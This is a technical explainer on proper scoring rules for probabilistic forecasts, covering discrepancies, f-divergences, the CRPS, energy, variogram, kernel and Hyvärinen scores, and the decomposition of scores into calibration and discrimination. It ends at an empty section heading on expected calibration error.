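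An example in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows how much a model's discrepancy can depend on the inputs. The outcomes at input x follow a normal distribution around tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Their standard deviation is 0.1, so their variance is 0.01 at every input. The model is a Gaussian process, a flexible method of curve fitting, trained on just two points on the curve, at x = −2 and x = 2. Under squared error, its discrepancy at x = 2 is less than 0.0001, so nearly all of the expected score there is dispersion. By x = 8 the model's mean has returned to its default of 0 while the outcomes lie around 1, which gives a discrepancy of 1 and an expected score of 1.01. The average discrepancy would therefore be close to 0 if all the test inputs were near 2, but about 0.5 if half were near 2 and half near 8.

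The paper also evaluates the same model with a second loss, which multiplies the squared error by the outcome if the outcome is positive and is zero otherwise. At x = −8 the model's mean is still off by 1, but outcomes are almost never positive, so the discrepancy drops from 1 to practically zero. As in the umbrella example, a discrepancy measures only the differences between two distributions that affect the chosen loss.

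The reference distribution can also be wrong, which limits what a small discrepancy can show. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models' simulations of each year's highest temperature from 1961 to 1990, at 154 places across Europe, with two "re-analyses", which are reconstructions of past weather from observations. One was European and the other American. Their main measure was the discrepancy associated with the CRPS, a score for numerical forecasts. The two re-analyses differed, especially near coasts. Three of the climate models came about as close to the re-analyses as the re-analyses came to each other, which the researchers call the best performance one might reasonably hope for. A still smaller discrepancy from one re-analysis could mean only that a model shared its errors.

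### Why a discrepancy is not a distance

A discrepancy is never negative, and it is zero when q = p. If the score is strictly proper, the discrepancy is zero only when q = p. It resembles a distance in these respects, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality.

The Brier discrepancy, (q − p)², stays the same when the model's probability q and the reference probability p are swapped, but most other discrepancies are not symmetric. If an event has probability 0.7 and the model gives it 0.9, the log discrepancy is 0.154. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.116. The asymmetry becomes extreme when a model rules out a possible outcome. A model that gives probability 1 to an event with probability 0.7 has an infinite log discrepancy, whereas a model that gives 0.7 to a certain event has a log discrepancy of only 0.36. The log discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,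 which averages over outcomes drawn from p, so it mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to outcomes that actually happen.

Because of this asymmetry, swapping the arguments changes the result. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues put the model first, but their formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over the model's distribution, whereas the divergence given by the log score averages over the reference distribution.

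A distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The Brier discrepancy violates this, because it is 0.16 between 0.5 and 0.9, but the two steps through 0.7 add up to only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. When the errors are small, a smooth discrepancy behaves like the square of a distance, so halving the error divides the discrepancy by roughly four. For an event with probability 0.7, moving the reported probability from 0.6 to 0.65 halves the error and lowers the log discrepancy from 0.022 to 0.006.

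For a yes-or-no event, the square root of the Brier discrepancy is the distance |q − p|. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is not the discrepancy of any proper score.

### Total variation and other f-divergences

For yes-or-no events, |q − p| is the total variation distance. In general, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It belongs to a large family of measures, the f-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratios of their probabilities:

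D_f = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, list the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Hellinger distance, the chi-squared divergence and total variation as well-known examples.

A theorem that Dawid and Musio state explains why most of these do not come from a proper score. If two models q and r face the same reference p, the entropy cancels from the difference between their discrepancies:

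d(q,p) − d(r,p) = S(q;p) − S(r;p).

The right-hand side is an average over outcomes drawn from p, so for a yes-or-no event it must be a straight line in p. The Brier score meets this condition. For models that assign the event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the difference is (0.6 − p)² − (0.9 − p)² = 0.6p − 0.45. With total variation, the difference |0.6 − p| − |0.9 − p| stays at −0.3 until p reaches 0.6, rises to 0.3 at p = 0.9 and then stays there. This is not a straight line, so no penalty assigned to individual outcomes can average to it.

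This matters because evaluators usually have outcomes rather than p itself. The natural substitute for p is a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed outcome y. Measuring the model against this distribution with a proper score's discrepancy gives back the score, up to a term that the forecast can't affect, but most f-divergences give an improper penalty. The table shows the penalties for four f-divergences and the forecast that minimises each penalty on average when the event has probability 0.7.

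| f-divergence | Penalty when y occurs | Best report when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 − q(y) | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1 − √q(y) | 0.84 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −ln q(y) | 0.70 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1/q(y) − 1 | 0.60 |

Total variation becomes the linear penalty, which rewards reporting complete certainty. The squared Hellinger distance also rewards exaggeration, though less of it, and the chi-squared divergence rewards reports that are too close to one half. Of these four, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence rewards reporting the true probability.

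Comparing the model with the observed frequencies of a few more outcomes does not necessarily help. Climate researchers had proposed the unsquared Hellinger distance for judging their models. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested it on an event with probability 0.25. With 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations, a model that gave the event probability 0.10 had a lower expected distance than a model that gave it 0.25. The problem disappears as the number of observations grows, because the observed frequencies approach p. If the evaluator knows p exactly, as with a simulator whose probabilities are available, total variation is a good measure of the gap.

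Unlike most discrepancies, f-divergences never increase when outcomes are merged or blurred. This is a desirable property if a divergence is meant to measure how easily two distributions can be distinguished from data. Suppose the true chances of a dry day, light rain and heavy rain are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a model gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The Brier discrepancy, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If the evaluator merges light and heavy rain into "rain", it rises to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. But merging them loses no evidence about which distribution is right, because the model understates both kinds of rain by the same factor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an f-divergence, stays at 0.081.

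When the entropy curve is smooth, the discrepancy is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a curve and its tangent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, it is also the only one that never changes when outcomes are merged without losing evidence. Under any other smooth score, the size of a discrepancy therefore depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides the outcomes.

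## Which scoring rules suit which kinds of outcome?

An outcome can be a category (the breed of a dog in a photograph), a number (tomorrow's temperature) or a vector (tomorrow's temperatures in fifty towns). Each kind has infinitely many proper scores. The common ones differ in how heavily they penalise a model for giving the actual outcome a very small probability, whether they give credit for probability placed on similar outcomes, and how much one has to know about the model to compute them.

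### Unordered categories

For categories with no natural order, the main choices are the log score, the Brier score summed over all categories, and the spherical score, all of which are strictly proper.

| Score | Penalty when category y occurs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln q(y) | 0 to infinity |
| Brier | Σ [q(j) − 1{j = y}]², summed over all categories j | 0 to 2 |
| Spherical | −q(y) / √(Σ q(j)²) | −1 to 0 |

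Here 1{j = y} is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. The spherical score divides the vector of probabilities by its length, which places every forecast on a sphere. Its discrepancy is the length of the reference distribution's vector times (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the forecast and reference vectors.

The scores differ most when a model gives a very low probability to the outcome that occurs. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the first of three categories and splits the remaining 0.1 between the other two, and the third occurs.

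| Probability of the third category | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.80 | −0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.82 | −0.0001 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.82 | 0 |

Under the log score, dividing the probability assigned to the observed outcome by 100 adds 4.6 to the penalty, however small that probability already was. If it was already small, the Brier and spherical scores hardly change, because they are close to their limits for this kind of error.

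The Brier and log scores still differ after averaging over outcomes. If an event has probability 0.01, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0199 miss by the same amount, so their Brier discrepancies are equal, but the log discrepancy of the first is about twelve times that of the second. The log score therefore suits problems where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters, such as forecasting rare accidents. However, a single mislabelled test example can make a model's average log score infinite.

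### Locality

The log score depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred, while the Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the model distributed the remaining probability. If the first of three categories occurs, the log score ranks the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) above (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) because it gave that category more probability. The spherical and Brier scores both rank the second forecast higher. Its Brier score is 0.45, against 0.50 for the first (lower is better), because the Brier score penalises probability concentrated on one wrong category more than the same probability spread over several.

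A score is strictly local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability, or probability density, of what happened. The log score is essentially the only strictly local score that is proper. To see why, suppose there are at least three categories and the penalty is a smooth function s of the probability given to the one that occurred. If the true probabilities are p(j) and the forecast probabilities are q(j), the expected penalty is Σ p(j) s(q(j)). For a proper score, q = p minimises this sum, so shifting a little forecast probability from one category to another must make no difference to first order at q = p. This requires p(j) s′(p(j)) to be the same for every category. Any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 can occur together in some forecast, so t s′(t) must be the same constant for every t between 0 and 1. Therefore s(t) must be a multiple of ln t, plus a constant.

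The argument fails with two categories because the two probabilities must sum to 1. Either one determines the other, so every score for a yes-or-no event, including the Brier score, is local.

Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. José Bernardo, who proved the result for densities in 1979, argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they give to a small interval around the truth. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have argued instead for scores that give credit for probability placed near the outcome.

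### Ordered categories

When categories have an order, such as low, medium and high flood risk, some wrong forecasts are closer to the outcome than others. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories in which the third occurs. One forecast puts all its probability on the first category and another puts it all on the second. The second forecast is closer, but both have a Brier score of 2 and an infinite log score.

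The ranked probability score fixes this by comparing cumulative probabilities. Let Q(k) be the total probability that the forecast gives to categories 1 to k. The score is

RPS(q,y) = Σ [Q(k) − 1{y ≤ k}]², summed over all categories k.

In the example, the first forecast has cumulative probabilities (1, 1, 1), the second has (0, 1, 1), and the outcome corresponds to (0, 0, 1), so the penalties are 2 and 1. The score is strictly proper and ranges from 0 to one less than the number of categories.

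### Single numbers

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the log score uses the probability density at the observed value. This causes problems when the quantity is not truly continuous. Rainfall, for example, has a positive probability of being exactly zero, which an ordinary density cannot represent. Rounded data cause another problem, which Gneiting and Raftery say emerged at a 2005 prediction competition. If a weather station records only whole degrees, a forecaster can concentrate the density in a spike 0.001 degrees wide at each whole number. This multiplies the density at the recorded values by about 1,000 and lowers the log score by about 6.9, without making the forecast more informative.

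The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids both problems by using the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability that the outcome is at most x:

CRPS(q,y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x. The entropy and discrepancy of the CRPS are therefore those of the Brier score, added up over all thresholds:

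H(p) = ∫ F_p(x)[1 − F_p(x)] dx

d(q,p) = ∫ [F_q(x) − F_p(x)]² dx.

The discrepancy is the squared distance between the two cumulative distributions. It is zero only if they agree, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. In the earlier example, where the temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 40 degrees, a model that predicted exactly 20 degrees had zero discrepancy under squared error. Its CRPS discrepancy is 10 degrees, because the two cumulative distributions differ by one half between 0 and 40.

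An equivalent formula uses two independent draws, X and X′, from the predictive distribution:

CRPS(q,y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. On its own, it would reward forecasters for stating no uncertainty. The second term removes that incentive, as subtracting q(1 − q) does for the linear penalty. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so one can compare probabilistic and single-number forecasts directly.

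For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has a closed form. Writing z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

The table gives the penalties of a standard normal forecast (μ = 0, σ = 1) for outcomes increasingly far from its centre.

| Outcome y | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
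| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50.9 |

Far from the centre of the forecast distribution, the CRPS grows by 1 for each extra unit of distance, while the log score grows with the square of the distance. A few extreme outcomes can therefore dominate an average log score, and a wider forecast distribution can reduce the penalty for them.

Gneiting and Raftery found this effect in 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest. They turned five runs of a weather model into a normal distribution centred on the runs' average, with a standard deviation equal to their spread times a factor. The actual errors were typically 1.55 times the spread. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS, 1.84 under the density version of the spherical score, 2.18 under the density version of the quadratic score, and 2.41 under the log score.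 They also tried an improper score, the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the observation. Its best factor was 0.02, which leaves almost no uncertainty in the forecast.

### Quantiles and intervals

Some models report only quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome has probability τ of not exceeding, so the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's demand for hospital beds is a number of beds that should be enough nine times out of ten. The quantile score of a reported value r is

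τ(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below it.

At level 0.9, the quantile score penalizes each bed too few nine times as heavily as each bed too many. Raising r slightly changes the expected penalty at the rate F_p(r) − τ, which is zero when r is the true quantile. The score is therefore proper, but it tests only that one quantile. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) notes that the CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1.

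Gneiting and Raftery show that many other scores are proper for quantiles. Applying any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both r and y before computing the penalty gives another proper score. With the logarithm, the size of an error depends on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome rather than their difference.

A prediction interval consists of two quantiles. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α/2 on each side, the interval score is a penalty equal to the width u − l plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. For a 90 percent interval from 10 to 20, the penalty is 10 if the outcome is 15 and 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 if the outcome is 23.

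Checking that intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, and then preferring the narrowest, may not be enough. Gneiting and Raftery tested this approach on a simulated process in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current value. They compared three ways of making 95 percent intervals over 100,000 steps.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
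| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method reduces width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest. It looks best on coverage and width, but the true quantiles get a better interval score.

### Vectors and kernel scores

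The expectation form of the CRPS extends to vectors if the distance between two points replaces the absolute difference. The result is the energy score,

ES(q,y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. One can also raise each distance to a power β between 0 and 2, and the score stays strictly proper for distributions in which the average of ‖X‖ raised to that power is finite. At β = 2 it becomes the squared error of the predicted mean, which is no longer strictly proper.

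Because the energy score adds up squared differences across components, a component with large numbers can dominate the score. If a forecast covers temperature in degrees and air pressure in pascals, the score will mostly reflect pressure. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026), which evaluates models that forecast many time series at once, therefore rescales each series before scoring. It uses only the mean and standard deviation of observations from before the forecast, so the scaling doesn't depend on the outcome.

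The distance in the energy score can give way to a more general measure of how different two outcomes are. A kernel score has the form

S(q,y) = E h(X,y) − ½ E h(X,X′),

where h is a symmetric function, or kernel. If Y and Y′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, the discrepancy is

d(q,p) = E h(X,Y) − ½ E h(X,X′) − ½ E h(Y,Y′).

It is the average difference between a model draw and a reference draw, minus the average difference between two draws from the same distribution. The score is proper only if this quantity is never negative. That holds if h is conditionally negative definite, which means Σ aᵢaⱼ h(xᵢ,xⱼ) is never positive for any outcomes xᵢ and any weights aᵢ that sum to zero.

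If such a kernel has h(x,x) = 0, one can assign every outcome x a list of features, possibly infinitely long, so that h(x,x′) is the squared distance between the lists for x and x′. The discrepancy is then the squared distance between the average features under the model and the average features under the reference distribution. For the CRPS, x has one feature for every threshold t, equal to 1 if x is at most t and 0 otherwise. The average of these features is the cumulative distribution function.

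Machine-learning researchers call this distance between average features the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and use it to test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. A kernel score is the squared MMD (or half the squared MMD, depending on the kernel's scaling) between the forecast and a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed outcome.

The Brier score and the ranked probability score are also kernel scores. If h is 1 when two categories differ and 0 when they match, the kernel score is half the Brier score. If h is the number of places by which two ordered categories differ, the kernel score is the ranked probability score.

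Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, apply the same idea to categories that form a network, such as a family tree of image labels. Mistaking a golden retriever for a Labrador is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant. A common measure counts the steps in the tree between the model's top answer and the true label, but it is improper. Suppose the two retrievers are 2 steps apart and the elephant is 6 steps from either, and the true probabilities are 0.4 for the elephant and 0.3 for each retriever. Reporting these probabilities puts the elephant first and gives an expected error of 3.6 steps. Falsely putting the golden retriever first lowers the expected error to 3.0. They instead use a kernel score in which h is the electrical resistance between two labels when each link is treated as a resistor. In a tree with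 identical links, this is the number of steps between the labels.

Unlike most proper scores, the Brier score has a symmetric discrepancy. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric discrepancy only if it is a kernel score, up to a term that depends only on the outcome. One of the conditions is that forecasters may put all their probability on a single outcome. Without it, there are exceptions such as the quadratic score for densities, ∫ q(x)² dx − 2q(y), which has the symmetric discrepancy ∫ [q(x) − p(x)]² dx but is not a kernel score. The square root of a kernel score's discrepancy also satisfies the triangle inequality.

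### Correlation between components

A forecast of temperatures in several towns can be right about each town but wrong about how the temperatures vary together. Adding up the CRPS for each town does not detect this error. The energy score does, but it changes only slightly when the error is present.

For example, suppose the temperatures in two towns each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. A forecast that treats them as independent raises the expected energy score from 0.871 to 0.879, about 0.9 percent. If the temperatures are instead independent and the forecast mean for one town is off by half a standard deviation, the expected score rises from 0.886 to 0.941, about 6 percent.

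Pinson and Tastu drew attention to this weakness in 2013, using pairs of normal variables. Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed it in higher dimensions in 2015 and proposed the variogram score as an alternative. It compares the predicted and observed differences between components:

VS(q,y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᶜ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᶜ)², summed over pairs of components i and j.

The evaluator can use the weights wᵢⱼ to emphasise some pairs, such as nearby towns. The power c is often 0.5. For the two correlated towns, treating them as independent raises the expected variogram score by about 20 percent.

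The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it can fail to detect serious errors. Adding 5 degrees to the forecast for every town doesn't change the differences between towns, so the score stays the same. Errors in spread and correlation can also cancel out. In the same example, the difference between the two temperatures has a variance of 1. A forecast of two independent temperatures with a variance of 0.5 each gives the difference the same distribution, so its discrepancy is zero even though both the spread and the correlation are wrong.

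The Dawid–Sebastiani score depends on the forecast only through its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances and covariances of the components:

DS(q,y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

For a normal forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the log score minus a constant. It is sensitive to errors in means, variances and correlations, but not to other errors in the shape of the distribution. For a single temperature, a forecast that gives equal chances to 0 and 40 degrees gets the same score as a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 20, whatever the actual temperature turns out to be.

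Researchers disagree about whether the energy score is a poor test of correlation. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that a change in a score should be compared with the random variation in the scores, so they judged the scores by a statistical test of the difference between forecasts. The energy score did comparatively well on this test in their simulations, including for errors in dependence. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that, on several sets of financial data, the energy score generally distinguished models less well than the other scores did. The variogram score with c = 0.5 failed least often to identify the correct model, while c = 2 sometimes separated models sharply but was often wrong.

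Ziel and Berk also propose scoring the dependence separately. They convert each component to its position within its own distribution, between 0 and 1, and apply a score such as the energy score to the copula, which is the joint distribution of these positions. In their studies, this distinguished strongly between forecasts with the right dependence and forecasts with the wrong one. But finding the position of an observed value requires the true distribution of each component, which the evaluator does not have. If the evaluator uses the forecast's own distributions instead, a forecast with too much spread can get a better copula score than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk reduce this problem by ranking the positions across the whole evaluation period.

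Each score misses something, so evaluators often report more than one. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) uses both the energy and variogram scores for models of how drivers follow the car in front. Errors in speed accumulate in the gap between two cars, so errors in the gap at successive moments are strongly correlated. If the two scores are best at different parameter values, the model's assumptions about random variation are probably wrong.

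Pic and colleagues describe a general way to design such checks. One can apply any fixed transformation to both the forecast and the outcome, then use a proper score on the result, and the combined score is still proper. The variogram score, for example, is the squared error for the transformed quantity |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᶜ. A flood agency could score forecasts of the total rainfall over a river basin in the same way, and a better score would then mean a better forecast of that total.

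### Computing a score from samples

Many models produce samples but no formula for their distribution. A weather model, for instance, produces a set of possible futures. The log score is hard to use for such models because the evaluator must first estimate a density, and in high dimensions the result depends heavily on the estimation method. The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, but it uses the inverse of that matrix, which doesn't exist when the matrix is estimated from too few samples. Ziel and Berk require more samples than the outcome has components.

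Kernel scores need only averages, which samples supply directly. Given m independent samples X₁, …, X_m from the model, an unbiased estimate of the score is

(1/m) Σ h(Xᵢ,y) − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ h(Xᵢ,Xⱼ), with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

Suppose a model of tomorrow's temperature produces the samples 18, 22 and 23, and the outcome is 21. The average distance from the samples to the outcome is (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2. The distances between samples are 4, 5 and 1, which average 3.33. The estimated CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 1.67 = 0.33.

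A simpler estimate divides the second sum by 2m² instead of 2m(m − 1), which gives 0.89 in this example. It is the right choice if the forecast consists of only these three values, with a probability of one third each. If they are samples from a larger distribution q, it is too high by H(q)/m on average, because it counts the zero distance between each sample and itself.

Averaging over more test cases does not remove this bias, which favours models that understate their uncertainty because they have lower entropy. If the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and each forecast consists of ten samples from a normal distribution with the right mean, the simpler estimate is lowest on average when the model's standard deviation is 0.83, rather than the correct value of 1. With fifty samples, the best standard deviation is 0.96.

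Forecasters call the unbiased version "fair". *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* uses the fair energy score, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) derives a fair version of a variogram score that compares each place with its neighbours.

With 10,000 samples, there are about 50 million pairs. If the samples are single numbers, sorting them avoids comparing every pair. If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₘ₎ are the sorted samples, the sum of the distances over all pairs is Σ (2j − m − 1) x₍ⱼ₎. For 18, 22 and 23, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, which gives 10, as before. No such shortcut exists for vectors in general, so Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each sample with only a few others when there are many samples. This makes the estimate somewhat noisier but requires much less computation.

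### Densities without a normalising constant

Some models give a formula for how probable outcomes are relative to each other, but not for the constant that makes the total probability 1. The density is q(x) = f(x)/Z, where f is easy to calculate and Z is an integral that may be too hard to compute. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, but an instrument records a value x only with probability k(x). The recorded values have a density proportional to k(x) exp(−(x − θ)²/2), and for most functions k the integral has no simple formula. Calculating the log score requires Z, because −ln q(y) = −ln f(y) + ln Z.

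The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives of the log density instead. For a single number it is

S(q,y) = (ln q)″(y) + ½ [(ln q)′(y)]².

ln Z does not depend on y, so its derivative is zero and one can use f in place of q. For the instrument, the score is κ″(y) − 1 + ½[κ′(y) − y + θ]², where κ(y) = ln k(y), and it involves no integral.

To see that the score is proper, take its average over the reference distribution and integrate the first term by parts. If the densities are smooth and fall away fast enough at the edges, this turns E_p[(ln q)″] into −E_p[(ln p)′(ln q)′]. Completing the square then gives

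H(p) = −½ E_p[((ln p)′)²]

d(q,p) = ½ E_p[((ln q)′ − (ln p)′)²].

The discrepancy compares the slopes of the two log densities. It is zero only if the slopes agree everywhere. The densities can then differ only by a constant factor, and they must be equal because both integrate to 1.

The Hyvärinen score is local in a weaker sense than the log score, because it uses the density in the immediate neighbourhood of the outcome. Parry and colleagues describe a large family of such scores, all of which can be computed without the normalising constant. The highest derivative of the density in the formula can be of any even order, but not of odd order.

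Because the Hyvärinen score relies on the slope of the log density, it can miss errors in the weights of well-separated peaks. Suppose the outcomes come equally often from two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5, and a model gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Near each peak, the slope of the log density is almost the same whatever the weights are. The slopes differ noticeably only around zero, where outcomes almost never occur, so the Hyvärinen discrepancy is below 0.0001. The log discrepancy is 0.51 and the CRPS discrepancy is 1.42.

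## What do proper scores say about calibration?

A forecaster can get a poor average score because the stated probabilities don't match how often the event happens, or because they match but hardly vary, so that wet days get much the same forecast chance of rain as dry ones. The average score alone doesn't show which is the problem, but every proper score splits into parts that do. Allan Murphy published the split for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived it for every strictly proper score with a finite number of outcomes, and credited DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for yes-or-no events.

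### Three parts of an expected score

For each forecast q that a model makes, c is the distribution of the outcomes in the cases where it made that forecast. If it rains on 60 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, then c is 0.6 when q is 0.7. The model is calibrated if c = q for every forecast it makes.

The outcomes in such a group follow c, so the group's expected score is its dispersion plus a discrepancy, H(c) + d(q,c). Averaging over all the groups, which E denotes here, gives

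expected score = E[d(q,c)] + E[H(c)].

The first term is the miscalibration. The second, the refinement term, is the penalty that would remain after replacing every forecast q with the matching c.

To split the second term, let p̄ be the base rate, the distribution of outcomes over all the cases together. Someone who always reports p̄ has an expected score of H(p̄). That person's expected score within each group is H(c) + d(p̄,c), so the average of these must also be H(p̄). Therefore E[H(c)] = H(p̄) − E[d(p̄,c)], and

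expected score = E[d(q,c)] − E[d(p̄,c)] + H(p̄)

= miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination measures how far the groups' outcome frequencies are from the base rate, and it lowers the penalty. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Meteorologists call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", which is confusing because a high reliability term means an unreliable forecast. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, the first term is the average of (q − c)², the second is the average of (p̄ − c)², and the third is p̄(1 − p̄), where q is the forecast probability, c is the outcome frequency in that forecast's group, and p̄ is the base rate.

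Suppose ten days are split into two groups of five. It rains on four days in the first group and one day in the second, so the base rate is 0.5. The table shows four forecasters, each of whom gives one probability of rain for days in the wetter group and one for days in the drier group.

| Forecasts (wetter, drier) | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
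| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | infinite |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

Under the Brier score, the overconfident forecaster who says 1 and 0 still beats the calibrated forecaster who always says 0.5, because the gain in discrimination (0.09) is larger than the miscalibration (0.04). Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster gets an infinite penalty because two days contradicted a certain forecast. Changing the forecasts to 0.99 and 0.01 makes the log score finite, but at 0.93 it is still worse than the 0.69 for always saying 0.5. The overconfident forecaster does better under the log score only if the forecasts are no more extreme than about 0.964 and 0.036.

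The last forecaster in the table has its two forecasts backwards, yet has the same discrimination as the second and third. Discrimination depends only on how the forecasts sort the days into groups, not on the numbers attached to those groups. Anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the two forecasts and lower the score from 0.52 to 0.16.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into an equivalent definition. Relabelling replaces each forecast q with some other value g(q), and miscalibration is the most that this can lower the expected score. The best relabelling is c. Discrimination is the difference between the best score from a constant forecast and the best score after relabelling. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

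Improving discrimination takes information. Bröcker calls forecaster A "sufficient" for forecaster B if A could imitate B's forecasts using only A's own forecasts and perhaps random draws. The forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2 can imitate the one who always says 0.5, but not vice versa. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much discrimination as the other under every strictly proper score. Miscalibration can cancel this advantage, as the log scores in the table show.

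### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, differs from discrimination. The forecaster who says 1 and 0 is sharper than the one who says 0.8 and 0.2 but discriminates no better. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Both criteria are needed because sharpness alone would favour anyone who claims certainty, and calibration alone cannot separate a well-informed forecaster from one who always states the base rate.

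They showed the second problem by simulating 10,000 forecasts of a number. For each one, they drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome y from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A common calibration check for such forecasts records F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table lists the four forecasters they compared and the expected CRPS of each.

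| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 0.56 |
| Base rate | Normal, mean 0, variance 2 | 0.80 |
| Unfocused | Half the ideal forecast, half the same curve moved by 1 in a random direction | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | One of three at random: the ideal forecast moved up by 0.5, moved down by 0.5, or widened to variance 1.69 | 0.61 |

All four produced an essentially flat histogram of F(y), so the check could not tell them apart. The CRPS separates them easily.

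A flat histogram is a weaker condition than c = q. For example, whenever Hamill's forecaster states a variance of 1.69, the outcomes have a variance of 1. If a forecaster satisfies c = q, the miscalibration is zero and the expected score is E[H(q)], the average entropy of the forecaster's distributions. Among forecasters calibrated in this strict sense, the one with the lowest expected score is therefore the sharpest, if we measure sharpness by the score's entropy.

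Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but deliberately stated the conjecture loosely. Bröcker proved a related result, that the recalibrated report c has the lowest expected score among all forecasts one could produce from a forecaster's reports.

The principle and the scores can conflict over uncalibrated forecasters. The principle excludes the forecaster who says 1 and 0, but the Brier score ranks that forecaster above the one who always says 0.5.

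### Expected calibration error

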